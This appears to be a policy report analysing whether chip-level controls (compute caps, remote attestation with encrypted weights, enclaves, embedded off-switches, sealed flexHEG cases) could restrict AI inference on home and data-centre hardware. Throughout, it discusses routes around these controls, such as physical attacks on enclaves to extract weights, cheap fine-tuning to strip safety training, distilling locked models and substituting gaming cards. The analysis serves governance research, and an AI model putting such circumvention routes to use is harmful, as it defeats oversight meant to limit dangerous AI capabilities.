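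Nvidia's cryptomining limiter had little purpose by the time the company removed it, because Ethereum had switched to a system that didn't need mining and Nvidia had a large stock of unsold cards. Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature* cites users' tests as evidence of the removal and offers only speculation about the company's reasons.

### How AI differs from mining

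Nvidia had an easier target when it limited Ethereum mining. Everyone who mined Ethereum had to run the same algorithm, because a different calculation earned nothing. By contrast, developers release new AI models all the time, and a programmer can rearrange a model's arithmetic without noticeably changing its answers. A detector for AI work would therefore need regular updates, which the chip's owner could refuse.

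Halving a chip's speed also hurt miners much more than it would hurt AI users. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn a miner about $5 a day, so the slowdown removed at least half of that income. A home user whose model slowed from 36 to 18 tokens per second would still have a useful model.

Nvidia could also start with a card that had never had an unrestricted driver. Cards already in use have years of unrestricted drivers, and anyone can keep a copy. Nvidia accidentally published one such driver for the RTX 3060, and it couldn't restore the restriction on the cards it had already sold.

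AI might be easier to limit than mining in other respects. Most people who run models at home don't earn money from them, so they have less reason than miners to look for a way around a limit. A government could also make it illegal to distribute software that removes the limit, which Nvidia couldn't do. A dense language model reads the same parameters, many gigabytes of them, from memory for every token, and few games are likely to share this pattern. A mixture-of-experts model reads a different selection of parameters for each token, so its pattern would be less regular.

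Nvidia also only needed to make the cards less attractive to miners than other cards, so a limiter that took more than a year to fail completely may have been worth the effort. A government that only wanted to slow the spread of AI might be satisfied with that kind of limiter too. But if it wanted to keep one dangerous ability away from everyone, a single working bypass would defeat the limiter.

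Like a licence check, a limiter on graphics chips alone would not stop the main processor from doing the same work. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reports that the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud advertises ordinary Intel server processors for running AI models, and that the South Korean company Naver is switching from Nvidia chips to these processors for some applications.

### Caps on computation

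A cap on the amount of computation avoids the need to recognise AI, because the chip only has to count operations. The trouble is choosing the number. The best-known threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which, as Ansari explains, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 27-billion-parameter model performs about 54 billion operations per token, so at 36 tokens per second one device would reach that number after:

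10^25 ÷ (54 × 10^9 × 36) ≈ 5.1 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 160,000 years

Even an RTX 5090 running constantly at its full 16-bit speed would need about 1,500 years to perform 10^25 operations, so a training cap set at that level would never affect inference on a single device. Yet 35 million home devices, each producing 36 tokens per second, would together perform that many operations in less than two days. A counter on each chip can't limit this total unless the cap for each chip is very low.

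A cap on computation low enough to limit inference would stop games first, because generating text takes so little computation, as Yuan and Long point out in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). An hour of text generation, or about 130,000 tokens, takes about 7 × 10^15 operations. If a government set that as the daily cap, a game using only a tenth of the RTX 5090's 16-bit speed would reach it in less than six minutes.

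The cap would also restrict some models much more than others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has more than four times as many parameters but needs only about 10 billion operations per token, so the same allowance would cover nearly 700,000 tokens.

Counting the data that the chip reads from memory would be somewhat fairer to gamers. Text generation keeps the memory busy nearly all the time. If a game kept it busy half the time, an allowance that permits one hour of text generation would permit two hours of play. A gamer would still use up the allowance in an evening, and so would a scientist running a simulation.

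Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) note in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* that export limits on chips' performance and bandwidth ended up covering top consumer products as well as data-centre ones. Gaming cards exceed such limits because they are fast, whatever their owners use them for.

Even if someone found a suitable cap, existing chips would enforce it poorly. The H100 already has counters for operations and for data sent between chips, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner because they were designed for debugging.

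### Limits on connections

Limits on the connections between chips can't restrict a model that fits on one device, because the device can run it without exchanging data with other chips.

Limits on network bandwidth wouldn't do much to stop people from combining a few home computers. Two computers can share a model by each holding half of its layers. For each token, the first computer sends its intermediate results to the second, which finishes the calculation. In Llama 3 70B, those results are 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kB at two bytes each. At 14 tokens per second, the connection has to carry about 230 kB per second, which an ordinary home network can handle. That is less than one four-thousandth of the gigabyte per second in BIS's example of a sealed group. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also interfere with video streaming and most other uses of a network.

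### Good AI and bad AI

If a chip could recognise inference perfectly and stop it without affecting anything else, a government could stop all AI on that chip or none of it, but it would probably want to stop only a small part. Lennart Heim, lead author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, has argued that no hardware mechanism can separate good AI from bad.

Whether inference is harmful depends on what the text means and what someone does with it. A company can use a model to find security flaws in its own software, and a thief can use the same model to find flaws in someone else's. The chip multiplies the same parameters in both cases. Even telling one family of models from another during inference slows the work down. Rahman and Tajdari cite a tool called WAVE that does this with 87 to 93% accuracy, but its measurements make the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

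Separating harmful requests from harmless ones would require a system that can interpret the text, such as a second model that checks each prompt and answer. A cloud company can run such a filter on its own servers, where customers can't remove it. On a home computer, the filter would most naturally go in the application, which the owner can replace.

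## Can remote attestation keep AI models off unapproved hardware?

Remote attestation could keep a future model off unapproved hardware if the developer released only encrypted weights and gave the key only to approved devices. It can't do this for models that people have already downloaded, and hardly any of the 35 to 66 million capable home devices support it. It does help with one weakness of a safety filter on a home computer, that the owner can delete it, because the developer could check that the filter was in place before handing over the key.

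### How a device proves what it is running

Attestation involves five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key, which shows that the chip is genuine.
2. At start-up, the device measures its firmware and software. A measurement is a short code computed from a file, so any change to the file shows up in it.
3. Whoever wants to check the device, called the verifier, sends it a random number that has never been used before.
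4. The device puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it. Because the number is new, the owner can't send an old report from before a change to the software.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that an AI server has to produce two such reports. The main processor reports on the software it has loaded, and the graphics chip reports on itself. The graphics chip releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after both reports pass.

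Both chips do the protected work in a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, an isolated area whose contents even the operating system and the machine's administrator can't read or change. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. If a home user ran a locked model, the user would run the chip, a company such as Nvidia would secure it, and the developer would control the weights.

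The attestation report covers the software the device loaded at launch. An ordinary program for running models has the same measurement whichever model the owner later opens. A verifier who cares which model runs must therefore require a program that accepts only certain models.

### Who could turn a device away?

Attestation gives the verifier information but doesn't stop the device from doing anything. A gaming PC that runs Qwen3.8 27B offline receives no challenge and sends no report, and the model works as before. The same limit applies to chips that would report their location. Attestation can restrict use only if someone withholds something the device's owner wants when the report is missing or unsatisfactory.

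Cloud companies could easily be gatekeepers for their own data centres, but they hardly need attestation to know which hardware they own, and they can already cut off a customer. At present, attestation is mostly a way for customers to check the cloud company. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud software that sends a user's encrypted prompts once the server has shown that it is running an authorised program in an enclave. Nobody outside the enclave, including Google, can read the prompts. This is good for privacy, but it removes one way a cloud company might notice misuse. The company could make up for this by requiring an approved filter inside the enclave.

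Online platforms have less power over what people do at home. A gaming service could require a report before letting a player join, but the player could later boot the same PC into a different operating system and run any model. A site such as Hugging Face could require a report before each download, but one person with an approved device could share the file with anyone.

Platforms may also be unwilling to take on this role. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose using signed licences to give an AI agent a computing allowance, and attestation to check what the agent has done. They accept that a commercial platform might not adopt such a scheme out of self-interest, and expect it to be used where a regulator requires it, where the users are also the people in charge, or inside an AI lab.

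Developers are the most promising gatekeepers because nobody else can run a new model until they release the weights.

### Weights that only approved chips can open

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models pushes their users towards less supervised alternatives, and that governments should keep the models available but govern the hardware that runs them. Under one of the proposed rules, models trained with roughly as much computation as today's frontier models would be "bound to attested deployment instances", so that nobody could make unauthorised working copies. Gomes doesn't set out a release procedure, but existing attestation services suggest one:

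1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the file. Anyone can download it, but it is useless without the key.
2. A user's device starts an approved program in an enclave. The program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to the developer with an attestation report.
3. The developer checks the report and uses the public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so that only this enclave can read it.
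4. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers the user's prompts. The user never sees the weights themselves.

Companies already use the third step for other data. Lugani and Narjala describe a service in which Intel checks an enclave on Google's cloud before the enclave receives its encryption keys.

The approved program could contain a safety filter and block the user from retraining the model. Retraining is a cheap way to remove a model's safety training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

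A device that has received the key could go offline and keep using the model forever. The developer could prevent this by having the enclave delete the key after, say, a week and request it again. The enclave would then need a clock that the owner can't turn back. Gomes points to a research system called Keyfort, which adds such a clock to enclaves and prevents owners from restoring an earlier state. Another system, TALOS, ties each running program to a unique identity so that the owner can't clone it. Neither was built for large AI models. Keyfort's published speeds, for example, are for moving enclaves that hold up to 16 kB of data, which is enough for keys but about a million times smaller than a 15 GB model.

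### Locking models on ordinary computers

Enclaves on ordinary processors are too slow to run a whole language model. *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at about 50 times, which would cut output from 36 tokens per second to less than one. The system it describes does most of the computation on an unprotected graphics chip, but first shuffles the model's weights into a secret order. The enclave stores this order and uses it to prepare each input. Without this step, the model produces random output.

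The enclave needs to do at most about 1% of the computation. Mohanty and colleagues also tested whether the disguised weights would help someone build a copy of the model. Copies that started from these weights were on average slightly less accurate than copies that started from random numbers. The models in these tests had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody could break into the enclave.

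DistilLock also has a different purpose. It lets a user train a smaller "student" model on the locked model's answers and keep the student, which is an ordinary model. A government that wanted to contain the locked model's abilities would have to prevent users from doing this.

Gomes also cites TBNet, which splits a model between the enclave and the rest of the computer. Running the whole model in the enclave would take up to 2.45 times as much enclave memory. At that ratio, a 15 GB model split this way would still need about 6 GB inside the enclave.

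It is unclear how well disguising a model's weights protects them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness shared by several leading schemes and used it to build close copies of the protected models. *Amulet* (2025) presents a newer approach, with a mathematical proof that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. This is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover the hardware of the enclave that holds the secret.

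Some locks don't need an enclave. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) altered models to work properly only on particular hardware. One method scrambles the weights using the number of clock cycles a chip takes to do a set of additions. But the RTX 3090, a gaming card, took the same number of cycles as the RTX A6000, a workstation card built on the same chip, so this lock couldn't allow a model on one card and block it on the other. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own.

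### Which hardware supports this, and how much slower is it?

The full scheme, with the whole model inside protected hardware, currently needs a recent data-centre chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia was the only company offering AI chips with enclaves on a large scale. The first of these chips, the H100, does not encrypt its main memory. Nvidia added memory encryption in the next generation, Blackwell.

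| Hardware | Can it run a whole model in an enclave? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | Yes, in a suitable server |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition | Yes, in a suitable server |
| Nvidia A100 | No |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | No |
| Nvidia GeForce gaming cards | Not on Nvidia's list |
| AMD MI300 | No, as of 2024 |
| Macs | No support documented |

The first two rows come from NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for customers who run protected software on its chips. The A100 and MI300 entries rely on a comparison of ten AI accelerators by Clifford and colleagues, which found enclaves only in the H100 and H200. A 2024 reply in NVIDIA Developer Forums' *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes an earlier version for the A100's generation as little more than a proof of concept. Even the DGX Spark lacks confidential computing, according to NVIDIA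 Developer Forums' *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

The RTX Pro 6000 is built on the same chip design as the RTX 5090 gaming card, so Nvidia might be able to offer the feature on some gaming cards. But Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the PC's main processor also needs its own protection, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. These are features of server processors, and ordinary gaming PCs don't have them. DistilLock's prototype used an older Intel technology, SGX, which Intel has dropped from its newer consumer processors.

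On hardware that supports it, the protection slows models very little if the system is well configured. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same B200 server with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured systems ran about 1 to 3% slower, while standard software ran 30 to 40% slower.

The difference comes mostly from how the processor sends work to the graphics chip. Each instruction passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test that imitated text generation, the processor sent 181 instructions for each step, and the protection increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software bundled all the instructions, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

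Larger models also tend to slow down less, because the chip spends more time calculating for each instruction it receives. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal speed.

The speed tests that Gomes cites are less useful here because they mainly concern enclaves on main processors. In *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 25.67 tokens per second inside Intel's enclave and 10.25 outside it. Protection shouldn't make a model faster, so the two setups probably differed in some other way. In the same study, graphics chips were on average 12 times faster than main processors.

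### What the lock would miss

Encrypting new models doesn't restrict the ones already released without encryption. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run many of them at home. For example, someone who has already downloaded Qwen3.8 27B can keep running it without a decryption key.

Gomes's rule would probably also miss many future models that people run at home. It covers models trained with about as much computation as current frontier models, but the models that fit on a gaming card are much smaller and usually take less computation to train. Gomes points out that such models may fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but his own threshold for locking could exclude them too.

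A lock on a model is also more fragile than a licence check on a chip. Defeating the licence check in Petrie's plan frees only one chip. But if someone extracts the weights of a locked model from one chip, anyone can run them on any chip with enough memory. The risk therefore grows with the number of users. If 10,000 customers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%:

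1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

Clifford and colleagues mention the leak of one of Meta's Llama models, which happened even though Meta had required users to accept its terms before downloading the model.

Users could also switch to a developer that doesn't lock its models. If Amazon had encrypted Ergo when it released the model in December 2026, anyone with a large enough server could have used Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, which was already more capable by Raschka's measure. The US government can't directly make Moonshot or Alibaba encrypt their weights. And a developer that locked its model to the hardware in the first two rows of the table would lose almost all its home users, who are a large part of the audience for small open-weight models.

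Gomes accepts that older chips would remain outside the system for years but doesn't consider this fatal, pointing out that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, also allowed long transition periods and still worked. This is a fair argument if the aim is to reduce the total amount of unsupervised AI use, because each reduction helps, as it did with those chemicals. The argument is much weaker if the worry is a single dangerous user, who needs only one unlocked chip.

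### Future models

The lock makes more sense for strong models that nobody has published yet. A developer might want customers to run a model on their own servers but consider it too dangerous to release openly. Several companies already do this. Buck reports in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that Google is offering a preview of its closed Gemini models on Blackwell chips wherever customers keep their most sensitive data. The chips protect the customer's prompts and, according to IT-Online, also protect the models from unauthorised access. NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement between Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI.

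These arrangements make closed models available in more places without publishing their weights, but they don't stop home users from running open models. They show that a developer can keep some control over a valuable model on someone else's premises, at least when the customers are companies under contract.

Developers could lock the largest open-weight models in the same way without excluding many people, since most users of these models need a server anyway. Ergo, for example, would fit at 4 bits per parameter on four B200s, which have 183 GB of usable memory each. If all the leading open-weight developers locked their next models, home users would keep the models they have now, but the models they can run would probably improve more slowly because the strongest new ones would be harder to compress, retrain or adapt for a small computer.

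Even then, customers could use a locked model's answers to train an unlocked one. A cloud company can look for customers who seem to be doing this, but a developer can't see the prompts on a customer's own server unless the approved program reports them. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their locks don't prevent this copying. The copy would usually be weaker than the original but might still have the ability that worried the developer.

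All of this depends on whether developers choose to lock their weights. Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial reason to do so. A company that publishes weights so that as many people as possible will use them has the opposite incentive, and would probably lock them only if the law required it or if it seriously feared misuse.

### When the owner holds the device

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes weaknesses that researchers found in 2025 in the secure enclaves of all three major makers, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. An attacker needs physical access to the machine to exploit them. According to SC Media, the weaknesses also affected the keys that sign attestation reports and, through those keys, Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

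Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel's response to the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats its position that the enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same view of its own technology, and Nvidia's protection has a similar exclusion.

The makers' position is reasonable for the enclaves' usual purpose. A bank that rents a server wants protection from hackers, other customers and curious staff at the cloud company. The data centre has locked doors and guards, and the cloud company would lose its customers if it tampered with the machines they rent.

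With locked weights, the person the developer wants to restrict may own the machine. A home user can open the case in private and take as long as they like. If someone obtained a signing key from an approved chip, they could make an unapproved computer look approved, and the developer would send it the key to the weights. Once the manufacturer learned of the theft, it could cancel the stolen signing key to protect later models, but it couldn't retrieve weights that had already leaked.

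Research on locked models mostly sets this problem aside. Zhou and colleagues and DistilLock both exclude attacks on the enclave's hardware, while Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the enclave was secure. A developer could reduce the risk by sending keys only to machines in data centres that it or an inspector had visited, but this would rule out home devices. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees put the chip in a tamper-resistant case, which might better resist tampering by its owner, but this would require new chips.

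## What could controls built into new chips reach?

Controls built into new data-centre chips could stop stolen or smuggled chips from working, and would be much harder for an owner to remove than a firmware check. But someone could run 10,000 copies of a 15 GB model on roughly 1,250 gaming cards, without any data-centre chips.

Engineers have worked out two main designs in some detail, but no manufacturer sells either. One spreads thousands of off-switches through the chip, and the other seals the chip in a case with a second processor that enforces rules.

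### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's firmware plan relies on a single check, so an attacker who gets past it can use the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small circuits instead, called security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right. It works like this:

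1. When the chip powers up, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip's owner passes this number to whoever issues licences, such as a regulator.
3. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

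The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. If each block used two licences a day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. Even then, the chance that a new number matches an old one would be about 1 in 10^25. The block holds only the public key, so an attacker could not steal a secret by scanning the chip.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is a tight budget once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even blocks five times as large would use 2.5% of the transistors.

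To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. A sudden change in voltage can make a circuit skip a check, but not reliably, and it would have to work on thousands of separate circuits. Rewiring the chip with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool for editing circuits, would take thousands of precise edits.

Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one flaw wouldn't unlock them all. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to supply 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess per second, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year.

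The licensing system is a more tempting target than the blocks. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could license any number of chips, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently stop all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups and requiring several parties to sign together. A design error in the blocks could also shut out legitimate users.

Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and the main opponent he considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion.

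### A sealed case with its own rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to be more selective than an off-switch, which treats all work alike. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant case surrounds both chips and their memory. The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the AI chip has done, or block work that breaks a rule.

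An authority could sign a particular model, with particular safeguards, as safe. Every flexHEG chip would then run that model without a licence, but would need one to run anything else. Of these designs, this comes closest to allowing only approved models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips used for inference could work this way, but warn that permanent approvals are risky because a model's dangers may emerge long after its release.

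Signed updates could change the rules. A chip might have to install one every three months or stop working, and an update might need signatures from several governments, so that no single country could impose new rules.

The case is the harder part to build. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a case whose walls contain a mesh of fine wires. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and a sensor responds by wiping the chip's secret keys. The sensor could also destroy the chip, for example with a burst of high voltage or by igniting a reactive material on its surface. A battery would keep the sensor working when the chip was unplugged.

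A recent data-centre chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the case without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are also a problem, because technicians can't simply open a case that destroys its contents. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware faults. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips, which works better for some network layouts than for others.

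It isn't clear how well the case would protect the chip. The best existing products of this type protect small cryptographic devices. Nobody has publicly broken the current ones, but Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could.

They don't estimate how much a flexHEG would add to the price of a chip, but their rough guess is that buyers might tolerate an extra 1 to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. Encryption would account for part of the added cost. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its ordinary connection to the rest of the server would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own. Encrypting the faster links between chips would take about 3%, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11%. They estimate that developing a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million,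 which is small by the standards of the chip industry.

Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs would probably govern only the most computationally demanding AI, because people could always find some chips without them. They call restrictions on small-scale computing "practically always largely futile" and suggest exempting small clusters of chips. Most home inference would be exempt under that rule.

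### How close are they to working?

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, cutting off cloud customers, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, checking a chip's location with software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, off-switches, licensing enforced in hardware, flexHEG claims |
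| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, chips with built-in networking limits |

Most of the mechanisms in the first row work through companies, customs offices or inspectors. The lower two rows contain the ones that would restrain an uncooperative owner who already has the chip. Ansari also notes that most of the 20 mechanisms were designed for training and that nobody has produced a comprehensive plan for governing inference. This matters less for off-switches, which stop both training and inference.

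Ansari repeats an estimate from CNAS's 2024 report that controls of this kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If the leading manufacturers started in January 2027, the first controlled chips would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031. Models that run at home are roughly a year behind the best closed models, so an ability that worried a government when the work began would probably be available in models that run on gaming cards before the first controlled chip went on sale.

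The first chips with built-in controls might slow AI work rather than stop all work. The cache restrictions that Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The restrictions would take full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. But the researchers leave the decision about when to slow the chip to another system, such as a licence check or a signed command from an authority.

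### Does the lock have to be perfect?

Three months after the RAND and CNAS reports came out, the security engineer Rohlf (2024) compared their proposals to digital rights management (DRM), which media companies use to stop customers from copying films and games. In both cases, the person the technology is meant to restrict has the product and can study it for as long as they like.

CNAS cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave as a lock that has held up fairly well. Rohlf replies that a state trying to escape export controls would invest far more than anyone spends on unlocking iPhones, so it would probably find any flaw that existed. He concludes that a control must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. A single software error could unlock every chip cheaply, so controls should make attackers spend more for each additional chip they unlock. He also argues that the controls offer no protection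 unless every sufficiently powerful graphics chip has them, because an adversary will use chips without them.

Petrie and Aarne argue that a flexHEG only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, and that inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would catch some of the remaining cheaters. They compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made violations less attractive without achieving perfect verification. The comparison is a poor one because the convention has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

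The general argument still holds for large operations. Off-switches spread through the chip would meet Rohlf's condition about cost, at least against physical attacks, because unlocking one chip wouldn't unlock the next. If each chip took a laboratory a week, unlocking 10,000 of them would take 100 laboratories about two years.

Rohlf's point about other chips is stronger for small operations. Someone who wants to run a 15 GB model has no reason to attack a controlled chip when a second-hand gaming card can run it.

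### A trillion-parameter model

Suppose every data-centre AI chip in use had a working control and no other chip did. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Four H200s have 564 GB in total, which is enough to hold it, but their successors would need a licence under this scheme.

Without a licence, someone could use 17 RTX 5090 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Six Macs with 128 GB each would also be enough if their graphics units could use three-quarters of the memory. An ordinary server with 768 GB of memory and no AI chip would be enough too.

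The speed depends on how many parameters the model uses per token. A mixture of experts that uses 32 billion has to read 16 GB for each token. Each of six Macs would hold a sixth of the layers and pass its results to the next. At 546 GB per second, reading those 16 GB takes about 29 milliseconds in total. If each of the six handovers on a home network takes a millisecond, the maximum speed is about 28 tokens per second. Real speeds would be well below that, but one person could still use the model.

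Linking the Macs adds memory but not speed, because only one Mac works at a time on a single conversation. Data-centre chips have much faster links (900 GB per second for the H100), so they can work on the same layer together. Four H200s can therefore read their shares of the model simultaneously, with a combined bandwidth 35 times that of one Mac. Spreading the model over the internet is much slower, and if each handover took 50 milliseconds, the six Macs would produce at most 3 tokens per second.

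One ordinary computer doesn't have enough memory to run this model, with or without the controls. The controls would mainly affect people who have data-centre chips and no licence. Some of them would give up, and others would build a slower system from uncontrolled parts.

### Ten thousand agents at once

A government might worry more about thousands of agents working in parallel, for instance looking for ways into computer networks, than about one person's questions. Data-centre chips are much better at running many agents at once because they process many conversations together.

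The number of devices needed depends mostly on memory. The table assumes a 15 GB model and 2 GB of cache for each agent. For each token, the chip reads the model once for all its agents, plus every agent's cache. The speeds are upper limits, so a real system would probably need more devices.

| Device | Agents per device | Tokens per second for each agent | Devices for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
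| H200 | 62 | 35 | 161 |
| RTX 5090 | 8 | 58 | 1,250 |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 4 | 29 | 2,500 |
| Mac Studio with M4 Max, one agent each | 1 | 32 | 10,000 |

The H200s would fill about 20 servers, which is a large operation for a criminal group but tiny for a data centre. That is far fewer chips than the 10,000 that Petrie's design is meant to protect, and an exemption for small clusters might also cover them. The sealed group of 256 chips in BIS's example could run almost 16,000 of these agents.

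Ten thousand separate Macs are no more than 0.03% of the capable home devices already in use. They wouldn't need fast links between them, since each agent has its own copy of the model and the agents would exchange only text. But a single group would struggle to obtain so many, unless it used volunteers' computers or hacked ones.

Gaming cards are the more realistic alternative. Cryptocurrency miners have filled warehouses with them before. IAPS estimates that each card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip, so 1,250 of them would cost less than 161 H200s. But they would draw about 720 kW at full load, compared with 113 kW for the H200s, and the operator would also have to buy hundreds of PCs to put them in.

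Combining the two cases favours data-centre chips. If all 10,000 agents used the trillion-parameter model, they would need roughly 260 H200s. Gaming cards could do the same work in linked groups of 24, but the operator would need nearly 1,900 cards and a lot of engineering skill. Each agent would also run more slowly, because every token would pass through 24 cards in turn.

Off-switches would be most useful against smuggling. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, and which the US Department of Justice broke up. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. If all of the chips were H200s, they could run about 330,000 agents. Off-switches would have disabled the chips when their licences ran out, unless the smugglers had obtained new licences through a front company.

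### What a stockpile of gaming cards could do

IAPS studied the same substitution on a national scale by simulating efforts by Chinese organisations to collect high-end gaming cards up to 2035. It found that a well-funded one could gather hundreds of thousands, or even millions. IAPS considers its largest scenario implausible because imports on that scale would probably lead the United States to tighten its rules. Better policy and enforcement could reduce the total to about a third.

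The study was mainly about training. IAPS estimated that a stockpile of this size could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Within five years, it could train a model with as much computation as IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but it would still fall short of the frontier. IAPS also expected data-centre chips to go from training about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 to five times as fast by 2035.

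These ratios don't carry over directly to inference. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, while agents that each fit on one card can run separately. With a 15 GB model and eight agents per card, 300,000 cards like the RTX 5090 could run 2.4 million agents. If enforcement cut the stockpile to a third, the remaining 100,000 cards could still run about 800,000 agents.

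IAPS recommends that manufacturers withdraw warranties and support from gaming cards they suspect are being used in data centres, and that BIS stop companies on its restricted lists from buying cards under the licence exception. These measures could slow a large buyer but would have almost no effect on a person with one card.

### Could gaming cards and Macs carry the controls too?

Off-switches would fit easily on a consumer chip. A thousand security blocks would use 0.2% of the 20 billion transistors on a cheap gaming chip.

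Using such a chip at home would be more awkward. In Petrie's main design, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the blocks then generate new random numbers. The owner therefore can't collect licences in advance, and a gaming PC would need an internet connection every time it started. About 47 million graphics cards ship each year, so after four years there might be 190 million controlled cards. If each had 1,000 blocks and started once a day, the regulator would need to sign about 2 million licences per second. Computers could handle that, but if the licensing service failed, people worldwide couldn't start their PCs.

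Petrie describes another kind of block that uses a counter instead of the random number, which would let owners download licences ahead of time. Each licence would permanently use up one bit of memory, and about 2,000 bits would be enough for five years of daily use.

A flexHEG case is a poor fit for a home computer. People open their PCs to clean out dust, replace fans and move cards to new machines, and a false alarm could destroy an expensive card. Petrie and colleagues also expect that early flexHEGs would need occasional physical inspections and therefore a register of owners and locations. Governments could inspect and register chips in data centres, but doing so in tens of millions of homes would be much harder.

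Like a firmware licence check, controls built into graphics cards and Macs would not stop ordinary PCs from running models on their main processors.

### Chips from other manufacturers

American rules could require Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple to build in these controls, but Huawei could still sell chips without them. IAPS expected Chinese-made AI chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards, and forecast that even a large stockpile of gaming cards would provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own chips. By that estimate, Chinese production would be a much bigger gap in the controls than hoarded gaming cards.

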